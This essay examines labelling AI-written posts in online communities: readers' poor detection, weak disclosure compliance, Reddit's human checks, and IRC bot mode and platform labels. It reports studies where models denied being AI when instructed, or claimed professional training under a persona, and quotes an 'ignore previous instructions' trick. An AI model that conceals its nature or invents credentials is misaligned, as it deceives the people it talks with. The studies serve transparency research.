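Leaving labels out doesn't keep trust as it was, because people start guessing. When Møller and colleagues gave discussion groups AI writing tools and no labels, they asked members which of the others they thought were using AI. Comparing the answers with how many members had used their group's tool at least once shows how far off the guesses were:

| Tool the group had | Members whom others believed to be using AI | Members who used the tool |
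|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8% | None offered |
| Chat assistant | 38.9% | 94.4% |
| Conversation starters | 37.7% | 71.7% |
| Feedback on drafts | 39.1% | 74.8% |
| Suggested replies | 43.6% | 64.3% |

People overestimated how many members were using AI when there was no tool, and underestimated it when there was one. The comparison exaggerates the second error because it counts somebody as a user even if they asked the chat assistant one question and then wrote their own comments. In three of the four groups with tools, members rated the replies they received lower. No group had labels, so the experiment can't show whether labels would have fixed any of this, but it does show that AI tools can damage a discussion even when nobody discloses them.

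Readers also suspect AI when they think writing is bad. Dibia examined 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers and found that 4.4% accused the book of being AI-generated. The share was 35.1% for books about generative AI and 5.7% for gardening books. Some reviewers had evidence, such as chatbot replies left in the text or an author who did not seem to exist. Others used "AI-generated" as a general complaint about shallow or formulaic writing, which people also produce.

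## Whether people comply, and whether hidden AI can be found

Some people won't label their AI text, and critics of disclosure rules point out that spammers and impersonators are the least likely to do so. Readers will therefore still have to guess about some posts, and whether a rule is worth having depends partly on how many other people follow it.

Suppose 30 of every 100 messages in a channel are AI-written. If people label 80% of these, 24 are labelled and 6 are not, so 6 of the 76 unlabelled messages (about 8%) are AI-written. If people label only 20%, 24 of the 94 unlabelled messages (about 26%) are AI-written. With no labels, the figure would be 30%. In general, if a share *a* of messages is AI-written and people label a share *c* of those, the chance that an unlabelled message is AI-written is *a*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *ac*).

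In the first case, a reader can reasonably treat an unlabelled message as human. In the second, the labels have barely changed the odds, and a reader who assumes unlabelled messages are human because others are labelled will be wrong roughly a quarter of the time.

### How many people follow disclosure rules

At its July 2026 meeting, Libera Chat discussed whether to make its policy on language models more explicit, because people kept deploying forbidden agents and some of the administrators thought the policy didn't cover their software. It decided to clarify the FAQ first and reconsider the policy itself in January 2027.

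The minutes don't include a count of agents, so we can't tell from them how common the problem is. But these administrators had written to the staff, which people trying to hide a bot would be unlikely to do, so at least some of the rule-breaking seems to come from confusion. Clearer wording could reduce it.

Disclosure has been measured better in academic journals. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) examined 5,114 journals, about 70% of which had a policy on AI. Nearly all of those policies required authors to disclose AI use. Among 75,172 papers published since 2023, only 76 disclosed AI help with writing, about 0.1%. The rate had risen to 0.43% by early 2025, but He and Bu estimated that for every paper disclosing AI use, about 40 showed statistical signs of it. If people labelled messages at that rate in the example channel, 29.5% of unlabelled messages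 would be from an AI.

The true gap may be smaller. He and Bu looked for disclosures in methods and acknowledgements sections, but some journals ask for them elsewhere, such as in a cover letter. Their method also can't distinguish a paper that a model wrote from one it only polished, which many journals allow. Still, about two thirds of the disclosing papers appeared in journals with an AI policy, and roughly the same share of all journals have one, so the policies may have had little to do with even these few disclosures.

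People disclose more when somebody asks them directly. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) reports that 7.0% of Elsevier's 2025 engineering articles included a statement that AI had been used on the text. Elsevier asks authors for a separate declaration in the manuscript. The share was 2.2% at MDPI, 1.4% at IEEE and at Wiley, and zero at two other publishers. Rates are much higher at some computer science conferences. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found disclosures in 40% of the papers accepted at EMNLP 2025 and 64% of those submitted to ICLR 2026. Nobody knows how many of the remaining authors had used AI, so these figures aren't compliance rates.

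Mohapatra and Pruthi also surveyed 109 researchers about what people ought to disclose. The respondents cared most about AI help with designing research, and about cases where a human had done little of the work. But the uses that authors disclosed most often were polishing text and editing code. Respondents also consistently expected authors to declare that they took responsibility for the AI-assisted work, but 98% of the EMNLP statements and 77% of the ICLR ones didn't include this. Authors may find it easy to disclose uses that nobody minds, so even if most of them disclose something, they could still be leaving out the uses that matter.

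Open-source software projects have a similar gap between rules and practice. In *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), 48.8% of the AI policies examined require disclosure. Li, Chase and colleagues (2026), in *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software*, looked at eight established scientific software projects whose forms for proposing a change ask about AI. In the median project, 4.56% of the proposals submitted between January and September 2026 disclosed AI use. The figure is probably too low, since automated searches miss some disclosures. It is also a poor guide to what most contributors do, because in one project a single person made 97% of the code changes that credited an AI.

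Many projects now include a file of instructions for coding agents, and some of these files tell the AI to hide its part. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) reports that among projects whose files cover commit messages, the notes that accompany each change, 7.4% forbid crediting the AI and only 3.5% require it. The reasons may be innocent. The Linux kernel's developers, for example, stopped requiring the model's name because they did not want to give companies free advertising, which was also Obe's complaint at PostGIS. But a contributor who works on several projects could easily carry the habit of not crediting AI from one to another.

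An administrator can also break a disclosure rule without deciding to. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 agents, 21 of which have no documented default for telling people that they are AI. Companies that sell agents to businesses generally leave this to the customer, and one company advertises that its browsing agent browses "like a human". Someone who connects such an agent to a chat channel with its standard settings has probably not disclosed that it is AI.

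*Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that the large social media platforms enforce their own disclosure rules more loosely than their other content rules. LeeYouk cites an audit in which platforms had labeled only 33% of the deepfakes that experts identified.

### Asking an account whether it is an AI

An operator who suspects an account can ask whether it is an AI. *RealityTest* (2026), a benchmark from the UK AI Security Institute, tests what happens when someone asks. The researchers first gave 784 people in 49 countries scenarios such as a customer service chat or an online date, and asked what they would say next to find out whether they were talking to a machine. Only 31% of the replies asked outright. Others asked personal questions ("Are you married?"), requested a video call, or tried to trick the software by telling it to ignore its previous instructions and write a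 pancake recipe. More than a third of the replies didn't explicitly test for an AI.

The researchers then asked 17 text models the direct questions while the models played roles in similar scenarios. The instructions did not tell the models to hide that they were AI. The models admitted to being AI in 8% to 92% of cases, depending on the model. GPT-4o, which the Zurich researchers had adapted for one of their treatments, did so in 13% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.1 in 86%. The wording of the question affected these rates more than the choice of model did.

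These rates fell when the researchers added "Never say you are AI" to the instructions of the best-performing models, which then admitted to being AI in 3–27% of cases. Claude Opus 4.6 admitted it almost 90% of the time with no role or special instructions, but less than 5% of the time with this instruction. The tests covered models released by spring 2026, and later ones may follow such instructions less often. But an administrator who wants to deceive people can choose the most compliant model available, including an older one.

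If an account says it is an AI when asked, that is fairly strong evidence that it is one, though people do joke about being robots. A denial is weak evidence, because the administrators with the most to hide are the most likely to have told their bot to deny it.

Asking a bot whether it is AI works better when its administrator gave it a personality without considering how it should answer. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) asked 16 models with public parameters how they had acquired their knowledge and what its limits were. With neutral instructions, at least 99.8% of their answers made clear that they were AI. When the instructions gave them a profession, such as neurosurgeon or classical musician, the rate dropped to 36.2%, and some models described medical training they had never had.

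Diep then tested whether added instructions would make the neurosurgeon persona disclose more often that it was an AI. Adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised the disclosure rate from 22.7% to 66.6%, while a general instruction to prioritise honesty raised it only to 26.2%. Anyone who runs an answering bot with a persona should add the specific sentence, which is easy to do. A label is still needed, because the instruction helps only people who ask, and even then a third of the answers didn't disclose.

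*Disclosure By Design* argues that developers should build the admission of being an AI into the model, because the people who deploy a chatbot can leave any label out of its interface. That would help in a channel where nobody knows who runs a bot. But for now, an administrator can instruct the model not to admit it's an AI about as easily as they can leave out a label.

### Telling AI text from human text

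*Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities* (Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner, 2026) tested whether 252 people in the UK could recognise AI by how it writes. Each participant saw three health questions from the Reddit forum r/AskDocs, all about either diabetes or back pain. Each question was followed by a reply from a verified medical professional or a chatbot, and participants judged who had written the reply.

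People who read about back pain averaged 2.02 correct answers out of three, and those who read about diabetes averaged 1.42. Guessing would give an average of 1.5. Half of the participants had the condition or lived with someone who did, but this made no detectable difference. Training people with annotated examples and telling them whether they had judged correctly also made no detectable difference. The better result for back pain might reflect the particular replies, since there were only three questions on each condition.

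The replies came from GPT-3.5, a 2022 model that newer ones have surpassed, and the researchers had removed giveaways such as "I am not a doctor". People today would probably be no better at spotting replies from a current model, and might be worse.

The participants' reasons help explain their errors. They took warmth and advice that seemed tailored to the asker as signs of a human, and formal language, repetition and generic advice as signs of AI. One participant suggested making a reply more human by removing the "vagueness, waffle and arse-covering". But many readers found the chatbot's diabetes replies warm and personal, which is probably why the replies misled people. Anyone can ask a model to sound warm, and many people write formally, especially in a second language.

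Readers may not realise how unreliable they are at recognising AI. Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 217 people for *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* and found them confident that they could do so. Some users of question-and-answer sites have complained that their answers were wrongly deleted under AI rules.

A group can do better than an individual at spotting AI-generated media. On the Reddit forum r/RealOrAI, people post pictures and videos for others to judge, and in some posts the submitter knows the answer. In *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, Elmas (2026) found that the community's combined verdict on these posts was right 72% of the time. The community mistook real media for AI more often than the reverse, and this tendency grew over the year.

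About 70% of the comments that gave a reason relied on features of the image, such as odd anatomy or lighting. Only 4% traced the image to a source, but the community's summaries mentioned sources about four times as often, which suggests that members recognised them as better evidence. Tracing sources can also help with text. When the IndieWeb visitor introduced itself, the footer of the website it mentioned was more revealing than its prose.

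Moderators can also look at how an account behaves. The IndieWeb visitor's slow replies were one such clue. Reddit's software checks how quickly an account tries to write or post, among other signals, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026). An agent's operator can add delays, as the Zurich researchers did, but inventing years of normal activity is harder. These cues also help identify only accounts that software runs, since a regular who pastes a chatbot's answers still posts at a human pace and has a long human history.

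### Why so many accusations are wrong

A detector that makes few mistakes can still wrongly flag many people, because most accounts are human. Suppose 50 of 1,000 accounts are bots, and a detector catches 90% of the bots but also flags 5% of the people. It flags 45 bots and about 48 of the 950 people, so slightly more than half of the accounts it flags belong to people.

The problem gets worse as bots become rarer. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) mentions an estimate that about 2.5% of Reddit posts between January 2022 and July 2024 were AI-generated. The share may well be higher now, but at 2.5% the same detector would be wrong about two thirds of the time:

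| Per 1,000 accounts | Bots flagged | People flagged | Accusations that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% are bots | 45 | 48 | 51% |
| 2.5% are bots | 23 | 49 | 68% |
| 5% are bots, and two independent checks must agree | 41 | 2 | 6% |

The last row assumes that the second check is as accurate as the first and that their errors are unrelated. Two programs that both analyse writing style wouldn't have unrelated errors, since they would probably flag the same formal writers. Combining a style detector with a look at the account's history comes closer. An operator who has only one suspicious message should look for more evidence.

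Some people may also be falsely accused more often than others. For *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), researchers ran 59,947 Reddit posts through a free detector that OpenAI had built for a much older model. It flagged 1.9% of posts by people who were probably autistic and 1.5% of posts from Reddit in general. That gap is small, and some of the posts may really have been AI-generated. But the risk adds up over many posts. If each post had an independent 1.9% chance of being flagged, someone who wrote 100 posts would have about an 85% chance of at least one flag. At 1.5%, the chance would be about 78%, so a rule that bans people after a single flag would eventually ban most regular posters.

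### Reddit's human checks

Reddit has tried to limit the damage from false accusations by letting suspected accounts prove that a person is behind them. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced the plan on 25 March 2026 in a post headed "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)" (PPC Land, 2026). The name tags are [App] labels for permitted automated accounts. According to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026), Reddit was already removing around 100,000 accounts a day, often before other users saw them.

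The checks apply only to accounts that look automated or, in Huffman's word, "fishy". Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* lists the initial methods as Face ID and passkeys, which let people approve a login on their own phone or computer. Reddit was also considering World ID, a face-scanning system from a company run by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Accounts that fail may face restrictions.

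Reddit prefers not to use government identity documents, but age-check laws may require them in some places, including the UK and Australia. Huffman promised that no system would reveal a person's real identity to Reddit, or their Reddit username and activity to the company doing the checking.

Many users were not reassured. CyberInsider reported that some threatened to leave if the checks endangered their anonymity. Neowin noted that people use Reddit to confess secrets, ask about sensitive subjects and report wrongdoing. It added that Reddit's co-founder Alexis Ohanian was also sceptical. On Slashdot, one reader argued that nobody should trust Reddit with identity data because it had sold users' posts for training language models. Another expected people to leave only if the checks caught too many humans.

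Reddit's promises partly address this concern. A passkey reveals much less about someone than a passport does, and most users will never see a prompt. But someone hiding from a violent former partner must still trust Reddit and its contractors to keep the two kinds of information apart, and accept that the rules may tighten later. The volunteers who run a hobby channel couldn't offer even these assurances, because they have no contractor to handle the documents and would see them themselves.

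Passkeys are the least intrusive check, but also the weakest evidence that a user is human. A Slashdot reader observed that they were never designed to show this, and that a determined bot operator could set one up. Even a perfect check would establish only that a person controls the account. The Zurich researchers could have passed it, because they reviewed every comment before it appeared. Reddit's site-wide rules allow members to post AI-written text, and each community can set stricter rules. Reddit's checks therefore help against unattended bots, but communities can't use them to tell whether members write their own posts.

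Reddit has kept adding measures against spam. Hutchinson (2026), in *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views*, wrote in July that Reddit's updated AI systems were stopping about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day. One target is companies that post disguised advertisements in the hope that chatbots will repeat them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026). The daily count doesn't measure what share of hidden bots Reddit catches, since nobody can count the ones it misses. Reddit's filters had removed some of the Zurich accounts, but the others lasted until the researchers came forward.

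### What a rule can do when some people break it

People respond to rules even when moderators can enforce them only imperfectly. By April 2023, volunteers on 18 sites in Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, had banned AI-generated answers. Moderators enforced the bans with detection software and their own judgement, and could suspend people who broke them. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (2026) compares these sites with others on the network that had no ban, using a detector to check about 230,000 answers. Before the bans, the share of answers that looked AI-generated was similar in both groups. Afterwards, it fell sharply on the sites with a ban and rose slightly on the others.

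Some of the fall may reflect deleted answers or people who learned to disguise their AI text, and the data end in April 2023. The bans also led people to ask about 13% more questions, perhaps because they valued human answers, but reduced the share of questions with an accepted answer within eight hours by 3.3 percentage points, from an average of around 17%. Even so, the result suggests that a rule can be useful even if moderators can't catch everybody.

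The journals' rules had much less visible effect. One plausible reason is that a journal author who doesn't disclose AI use rarely faces consequences, whereas someone who posted AI answers on Stack Exchange might lose their account. A channel is closer to Stack Exchange, because its operators can act on a message within minutes.

A rule also tells honest people what others expect of them. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) argues that clear journal policies make a missing declaration stand out and give editors grounds to challenge doubtful papers, even if some authors refuse to disclose. One search found 1,221 papers with a visible declaration up to August 2024, and the same search found 4,647 a year later.

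A disclosure rule may be most useful to operators because it gives them grounds to act. They can remove a hidden bot for concealing that it is a bot, rather than having to argue about whether it did any harm. Wikipedia's editors could block TomWikiAssist for running without approval, and didn't have to settle first whether its articles were accurate.

Making concealment a breach of the rules also changes the incentives. In the earlier example, disclosure lowered trust by 18 points and exposure lowered it by 30, so hiding had the smaller expected loss if the chance of exposure was below 60%. Suppose an exposed person would also lose their place in the channel, raising the total loss to the equivalent of 90 points. Hiding would then have the smaller expected loss only if the chance of exposure was below 20%, and a regular who posts often would have trouble keeping it that low.

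Operators can also reduce the disadvantages of disclosing AI use. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026) found that many open-source projects ask contributors about AI use but say they don't mean to police which tools people choose. Reviewers use the answer to decide how closely to check the work. If people in a support channel judge labelled answers fairly, posters have less reason to leave the label off.

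None of this deters someone who creates an account to post once and abandon it. An operator can only delete what such people post and keep the channel's other spam defences in place.

At Libera Chat's July meeting, members disagreed about how strictly to enforce a rule on bot mode. They leaned towards requiring it for bots that send text from a language model, then discussed whether to require it for all bots. One proposal was only to recommend it strongly. Somebody objected that staff can't enforce a recommendation, and that a weakly enforced requirement might be better. But the members didn't want to leave a rule deliberately unenforced for long, and they postponed the question.

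Requiring labels seems the better choice for bots that use language models. The rule would be worthwhile even if staff didn't search for unmarked bots, as long as they acted on the ones people reported. Finding a hidden bot and doing nothing would undermine the rule, because only honest administrators would then bear its burden.

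## Ways to mark what an AI posts

A community that requires labels also has to decide what counts as one. Libera.Chat's policy calls for an explicit mark on model-generated text and a clear label on every bot, but mostly leaves the format to the people who run the software. They can put the mark in the message itself, in the account's name or profile, or in a hidden field that only some chat programs display. The choice affects who sees the mark and whether it is still there when someone later reads the message in a log.

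### A prefix on every line

The simplest method is to put a short marker at the start of the text. Suppose the operators of the mail software channel have admitted an answering bot with the nickname filterbot, and a newcomer asks it why the spam filter stopped working after an update. The channel might then show:

```
03:12:04  filterbot  [LLM] The update moved the filter's settings to a new folder, so the old file no longer has any effect.
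03:12:05  priya      is the wiki down for anyone else?
03:12:06  filterbot  [LLM] Copy filter.conf into the new folder and restart the program.
03:12:08  filterbot  [LLM] If the filter still doesn't start, post the last ten lines of its log here.
```

Everyone in the channel sees the marker, whatever program they use. It appears three times because each line break in the model's answer starts a new message, and a long paragraph has to be split to fit IRC's limit of 512 bytes per message. *Message Tags*, a specification by Sokolov, Kochen and colleagues for attaching extra data to messages, keeps that limit.

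Those 512 bytes have to hold the sender's nickname and address, the channel's name, and the text. If filterbot connects from mail.example.org to #mailhelp, everything but the text takes about 54 bytes. The marker and the space after it take 6 more, which leaves about 452 for the answer. An English answer of 1,500 characters needs at least four messages. Cyrillic letters take two bytes each, so a Russian answer of the same length would need about seven.

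According to Libera Chat's FAQ, a bot can normally send one message every two seconds, so other people's lines often land in the middle of an answer, as Priya's did. If filterbot had marked only its first line, the other two would have looked unmarked to anyone who joined at 03:12:05 or who later searched the log for "filter.conf".

Some bot software splits long messages automatically, and if the administrator's code adds the marker before the split, only the first piece has it. The code should split the answer first, leaving room for the marker, and then add the marker to every piece. Asking the model to write the marker is less reliable, because the model may leave it out or a member may get it to do so. Even a model that always wrote the marker would put it only at the top of the answer, so the later pieces would be unmarked.

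She wrote in late 2026 that Libera.Chat still planned to support multiline messages, which would let a bot send a whole answer as one message. People whose programs lack the feature would presumably receive separate lines, so every line would still need its marker.

Because the prefix is part of the text, it goes wherever the text goes. If a bridge copies filterbot's answer to Discord, the people there see [LLM] too. The prefix also stays in public logs, in search results, and in any line somebody copies into an email, unless they delete it. Many IRC programs can hide lines that match a pattern, so a member who objects to language models can filter out everything that starts with [LLM] without the operators' help.

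The marker should be plain characters rather than grey or italic text. According to Libera.Chat's *Channel Modes*, operators can switch on a setting that strips colour and formatting from every message, which would make the bot's answers look like everyone else's. A newcomer who has never heard of an LLM learns little from that abbreviation, so [AI] may work better in a channel for the general public.

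A prefix can also distinguish a person's messages from a model's when both come from the same nickname. In Libera Chat's 2025 April Fools post, staff members were supposed to run the scripts, with [LLM] in front of the automatic replies. A label on a staff member's account would have been wrong whenever that person typed a message.

### Names, profile text and voice

People can't learn from the prefix whom to contact when the bot starts posting nonsense. Libera.Chat's policy separately requires that people be able to trace a bot to its administrator, and the text moonmoon published suggests putting this information in the bot's real-name field and its cloak.

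The real-name field is a line of free text that every IRC program sends when it connects. Other people can see it by typing /whois and the nickname. Filterbot's administrator could enter "LLM support bot, run by ana, complaints in #mailhelp", which takes a minute. The network doesn't check the field, so an administrator can leave it uninformative or enter somebody else's name.

A cloak replaces the connection's internet address with a piece of text. Libera.Chat's staff have cloaks that begin with libera/staff/, so a user who gets a message from a supposed staff member can check for one. The administrator can't simply type in a cloak, as they can a real name, so a cloak takes more effort to get but is harder to fake. Many programs show the cloak at the top of a private conversation, so some people will see it without looking anything up.

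Few people type /whois before answering a message. Many more see a nickname like filterbot, because it appears beside every line and stays even in plain-text logs. But putting "bot" in a bot's name is only a convention. Loki the Cat and the IndieWeb community's Loqi are bots with names that a person could have chosen, and people can put "bot" in their own nicknames.

Voice is the one mark in this group that the operator controls. In most programs it puts a + beside the nickname, and the operator can add it without the administrator's cooperation. Administrators also have a reason to want it, because it protects the bot from measures that would treat a burst of messages as spam. But operators give voice to people too, so the + doesn't show that a poster is a bot unless the topic explains it. Many logs also leave it out.

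A bot can also describe itself when somebody asks. On Tilde.chat, an IRC network for small shared computers that people use for fun and learning, Miles's *Standardising IRC Bot Behavior* requires every bot to respond when somebody types !botlist. The reply must name the maintainer and list the commands the bot understands, and it may include a short description of what the bot is for. The exclamation mark is fixed even if the bot's other commands start with a different character, so a newcomer can find all the bots in a channel with one command.

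Making the description optional seems a mistake, since it is the natural place to mention a language model. The list also omits any bot whose administrator ignores the rule, because that bot stays silent when somebody types !botlist, just as a person would. This weakness is harder to fix.

### Bot mode on IRC

Several kinds of IRC server already let a bot declare itself, but they used different letters and conflicting reply codes. Oaks (2021), in *Bot Mode*, wrote a common specification, which belongs to IRCv3, a set of extensions to IRC. It works like this:

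1. When filterbot connects, the server sends it a list of the features it supports. If bot mode is among them, the list has an entry such as BOT=B, in which B is the letter that turns the mode on.
2. Filterbot sends the command MODE filterbot +B, and the server confirms the change.
3. When anyone looks filterbot up with /whois, the server includes an extra reply with the code 335 and a short text such as "is a Bot on IRCv3".
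4. When somebody's program requests details of everyone in the channel with the WHO command, filterbot's entry has the letter B among its flags. A person's entry has only H for present or G for away, plus any symbols for status such as voice.
5. The server should also attach a hidden tag, bot, to everything filterbot does, including joining a channel and posting. It may send the tag only to programs that have asked to receive tags.

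A program that asked for tags receives filterbot's message in this form:

```
@bot :filterbot!~bot@mail.example.org PRIVMSG #mailhelp :[LLM] Restart the program.
```

A program that didn't ask receives this:

```
:filterbot!~bot@mail.example.org PRIVMSG #mailhelp :[LLM] Restart the program.
```

People rarely see either line, because their programs turn it into a nickname and some text. A program that recognises the tag might add an icon or grey out the nickname. In any other program, the message looks as though a person could have sent it, apart from the prefix.

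A chat program may also receive the bot tag without showing it. The bot mode specification's list of supporting software includes WeeChat, mIRC and IRCCloud. Irssi and The Lounge are on the equivalent list for message tags but not on the one for bot mode, so their users may receive the tag and see no sign of it. Sokolov and colleagues advise using tags attached by people's own programs only for non-critical information, because nobody can be sure that other programs will display them. The bot tag has the same limitation. It is also lost when a bridge passes on only the text, or when a log records only nicknames and messages.

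The tag is hard to forge because the server adds it. If a person's program sends such a tag, the server must remove it before passing the message on, so nobody can add it to their own or anyone else's messages to make a bot look responsible. On Libera.Chat, a bot also can't turn the mode off while it is in a channel, so once filterbot has joined with the mode on, the server keeps reporting it as a bot, however the model behaves.

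The administrator still decides whether to turn the mode on. The mode doesn't show who runs the bot, as She pointed out, and it doesn't show whether the bot uses a language model. A bot that has announced the same weekly meeting for fifteen years gets the same flag as one that writes its own replies. The flag is useful to people who only want to know which nicknames are software, but not to people who are happy with the meeting bot and want to avoid language models.

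### Keeping unapproved bots out of a channel

Libera.Chat was slow to adopt bot mode. An earlier post, *New And Upcoming IRCv3 Features*, had called it "nice to have in principle" but mentioned unresolved difficulties, including getting bots to use it. In late 2026 the network introduced user mode +B, which marks a connection as a bot. It also added a channel mode, confusingly also called +B, which lets operators use that mark to restrict which bots may enter a channel.

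With channel mode +B on, a bot can't join unless it matches an entry on the channel's list of invite exemptions. If it is already in the channel, it can't post unless it has voice or is an operator. The setting doesn't affect the network's own service bots, ChanServ and ozone. An operator who wants to admit filterbot and no other bot could do it in this order:

1. Add filterbot's registered account to the exemption list with /mode #mailhelp +I $a:filterbot.
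2. Give filterbot voice.
3. Turn on the restriction with /mode #mailhelp +B.

An operator who does the last step first will silence any bot in the channel that doesn't already have voice. She recommended the restriction for channels in general, but only after operators have made sure it won't disrupt the bots they want. Filterbot also has to log in to its account before it joins, or the server won't recognise it as exempt.

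If a channel has the restriction and a nickname in it has the bot flag, members and network staff can be reasonably sure that the operators approved that bot. Without the restriction, they would have to ask an operator or search for an old announcement.

A channel restriction only stops bots that declare themselves. An administrator whose bot can't get in could leave the channel alone or ask for permission, but turning off bot mode and trying again takes the least work. The restriction alone therefore gives administrators a small reason not to use bot mode, and only a rule that bots must use it, with a penalty for those that don't, can outweigh this.

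Libera.Chat doesn't require bot mode yet. Its policy requires a clear label, and staff highly recommend that all bots turn on bot mode before joining any channel, but an administrator can still comply by other means, such as the real-name field. In January 2027, Libera.Chat members will consider again whether to require the mode. The main argument for it in July was that it tags each message.

Tilde.chat requires every bot to set bot mode when it connects or soon after. InspIRCd's *The "botmode" Module (v4)* describes the version in another widely used server program, which lets operators ban the bots that connect from a particular address without banning the people there. The person who runs the server can also stop bots from receiving a channel's earlier messages when they join. Unlike a label on posts, this limits what bots can read.

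### Labels on Reddit, Discord, Slack, Mastodon and Bluesky

On a large platform, one company controls both the accounts and the app where most people read their posts, so it can show a label to everyone at once. Reddit's [App] label has two versions. According to Help Net Security, apps that developers build with Reddit's own tools get the label "Developer Platform App", and other permitted automated accounts get "App". Reddit notified accounts it had identified as automated and asked developers to register the rest, partly so it can contact them.

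Reports differ about where Reddit's label appears. Social Media Today describes it as part of the username, whereas Help Net Security reports that Reddit moved its labels from the content that apps posted to account profiles on 31 March 2026. If the label is only on the profile, the change made it less visible, because someone who reads a discussion without clicking on names will miss it.

Huffman overstated slightly when he told Reddit's users that the label means they are dealing with "a machine, not a person". PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026) gives the example of a volunteer moderator who uses a script for repetitive tasks and types every comment by hand. The script might get the account labelled, and readers would then take the moderator's own comments for a machine's. Huffman acknowledged this grey area. To avoid the problem, Reddit encourages people to keep separate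 accounts for their software and for themselves, much as Santilli suggested at PostGIS.

Discord, a chat service that many hobby and gaming groups use, puts a label beside the name of each account that a developer has registered as an app. The label used to read BOT and now reads APP, which annoyed some users. In the support forum thread *Change "APP" back to "BOT"*, one person said that administrators are confused when a member installs an app for their own use and runs it in a shared channel, because the administrators never added it. Another suggested using BOT for software that administrators installed and APP for software that a member brings along, so the label would also tell readers who had added it.

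In a similar thread, *Change "app" back to "bot"*, a developer wanted to choose the tag because "App" didn't fit. The complaints come from people who cared enough to post, but their objection to the word is reasonable because "App" also describes the Discord program itself and doesn't indicate that the account may hold a conversation.

Slack, which workplaces use for group chat, also puts APP beside the names of apps that post as themselves. But with permission, an app can post through a person's account, and the message then appears under that person's name. When a coworker's ChatGPT asks for help, as happens at OpenAI, the label appears only if the assistant posts under its own identity. If it posts as the coworker, someone has to state in the message that a model wrote it.

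On Mastodon, the most widely used software on the Fediverse, account holders label their own accounts as automated. Fedi.Tips' *Why are some accounts marked “Automated” on Mastodon?* says this takes one tick box on the profile editing page, and calls it polite if nobody monitors the account. Mastodon's documentation says that ticking the box adds a bot icon to the profile, which the software treats only as a visual indication. A reader who gets a reply from a bot like Loki the Cat would therefore have to open its profile to find the icon.

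The profile can also show who runs the bot. Mastodon gives each account four rows for extra details, and the bot's administrator could use one to link to their own website. If that site links back to the profile in the right way, Mastodon puts a tick beside the link to confirm that the two belong together. This is better evidence of who is responsible than the real-name field on IRC, where anyone can type any name. Individual Mastodon servers can demand more. For example, Hachyderm's *Bot and Post Automation* rules require all bots to be verified with the server.

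Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter, has a comparable label. Bluesky runs on a system called AT Protocol, whose programming guide *Build an Agent* recommends that a bot add a label to its own profile and provides the code. The label is for moderation tools as well as readers, and Bluesky's app has a setting for it.

Labelling a bot may not protect it from moderators. According to the anonymous blog astral100, Bluesky suspended Amebo, a clearly labelled bot that used Claude to answer questions about a 2026 conference, on its first day and later restored it. The blogger argues that transparency exposed the bot. This is one person's account of one case, and Bluesky apparently gave no reason, so the suspension may have had nothing to do with the label. But if moderators do find labelled bots first because they are easy to find, the people who run bots will notice, and a platform that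 wants voluntary labels should make sure its moderators can tell a permitted bot from spam.

X, formerly Twitter, has done the most to connect a bot with a person. X's rules in *About automated account labels* require an automated account to show a label and stay connected to a human-run account. According to X's developer documentation, bots created through its programming interface carry the words "Automated by" and the name of the account that owns the software. Readers can see from this label that software runs the account and whom to complain to. On IRC, they need a flag and a /whois to learn both.

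Discord, Slack and X attach these labels to accounts that developers create as bots, so the developer can't forget the label. People can avoid the label by signing up for an ordinary account and letting software use it. The Zurich researchers did this on Reddit, where their accounts looked like other members' accounts. Registering them as apps would have ended the experiment.

### When a person had some help from a model

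Ana is a person who only sometimes uses a model to write, so none of the account labels fit her and she would have to mark individual messages. Reddit's site-wide rules don't require her to. According to PPC Land, Huffman called AI-assisted writing "part of how people will communicate in the future (albeit annoying)".

On IRC, [LLM] at the start of the line is the obvious choice for an answer that Ana pastes from a chatbot. If she wrote half of the message herself, the same marker misleads people in the other direction, because it attributes her own experience to the model. She can avoid this by putting the two parts on separate lines:

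```
14:40:10  ana  I had this too. Deleting the cache folder fixed it, not sure why.
14:40:31  ana  [LLM] The update may have changed the cache format, so old files could block the filter.
```

The newcomer can now judge how much weight to give each line. The web-platform-tests rule for discussions uses the same idea, one that suits IRC because each line there has to make sense on its own.

A marker doesn't work when the model's contribution runs through the whole message, as in a translation. A few words of explanation are more informative. "(machine translation from Portuguese)" lets readers allow for an odd phrase and ask the poster what they meant. If the poster has checked an AI draft, "ChatGPT wrote this, I tested steps 1 and 2" lets a newcomer see that the poster hasn't tested step 3. A message needs no note if the AI only corrected its spelling.

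On IRC, a person's program can attach hidden tags to a message, and nothing in the general specification would prevent a tag for AI help. Such a tag would let people's programs control how much to display. On Libera.Chat, though, staff approve these tags one at a time, and the network wouldn't pass on one that a program had invented. The approved tags cover matters like showing that somebody is typing. Even on a network that allowed a tag for AI help, Ana would be relying on the newcomer's program to show something that the newcomer needs to know.

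Every format is weak in that Ana has to remember to use it each time, even though her message would look more impressive without it. A chat program can do some of this work for her. If she uses a built-in button to translate or draft a reply, the program has a record that a model was involved and could insert the note for her to edit or delete. If she copies text from a browser window, no program in the channel has that record.

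### The methods compared

The last column of the table shows how hard each method makes it for an administrator or author to leave AI posts unmarked if they would prefer to.

| Method | Who sees it | After copying, bridging or logging | Effort | Resistance to omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix on every line | Everyone who reads the line | Stays, unless somebody deletes it | A little code, once | Low, although a missing prefix is easy to prove once people know the nickname is a bot |
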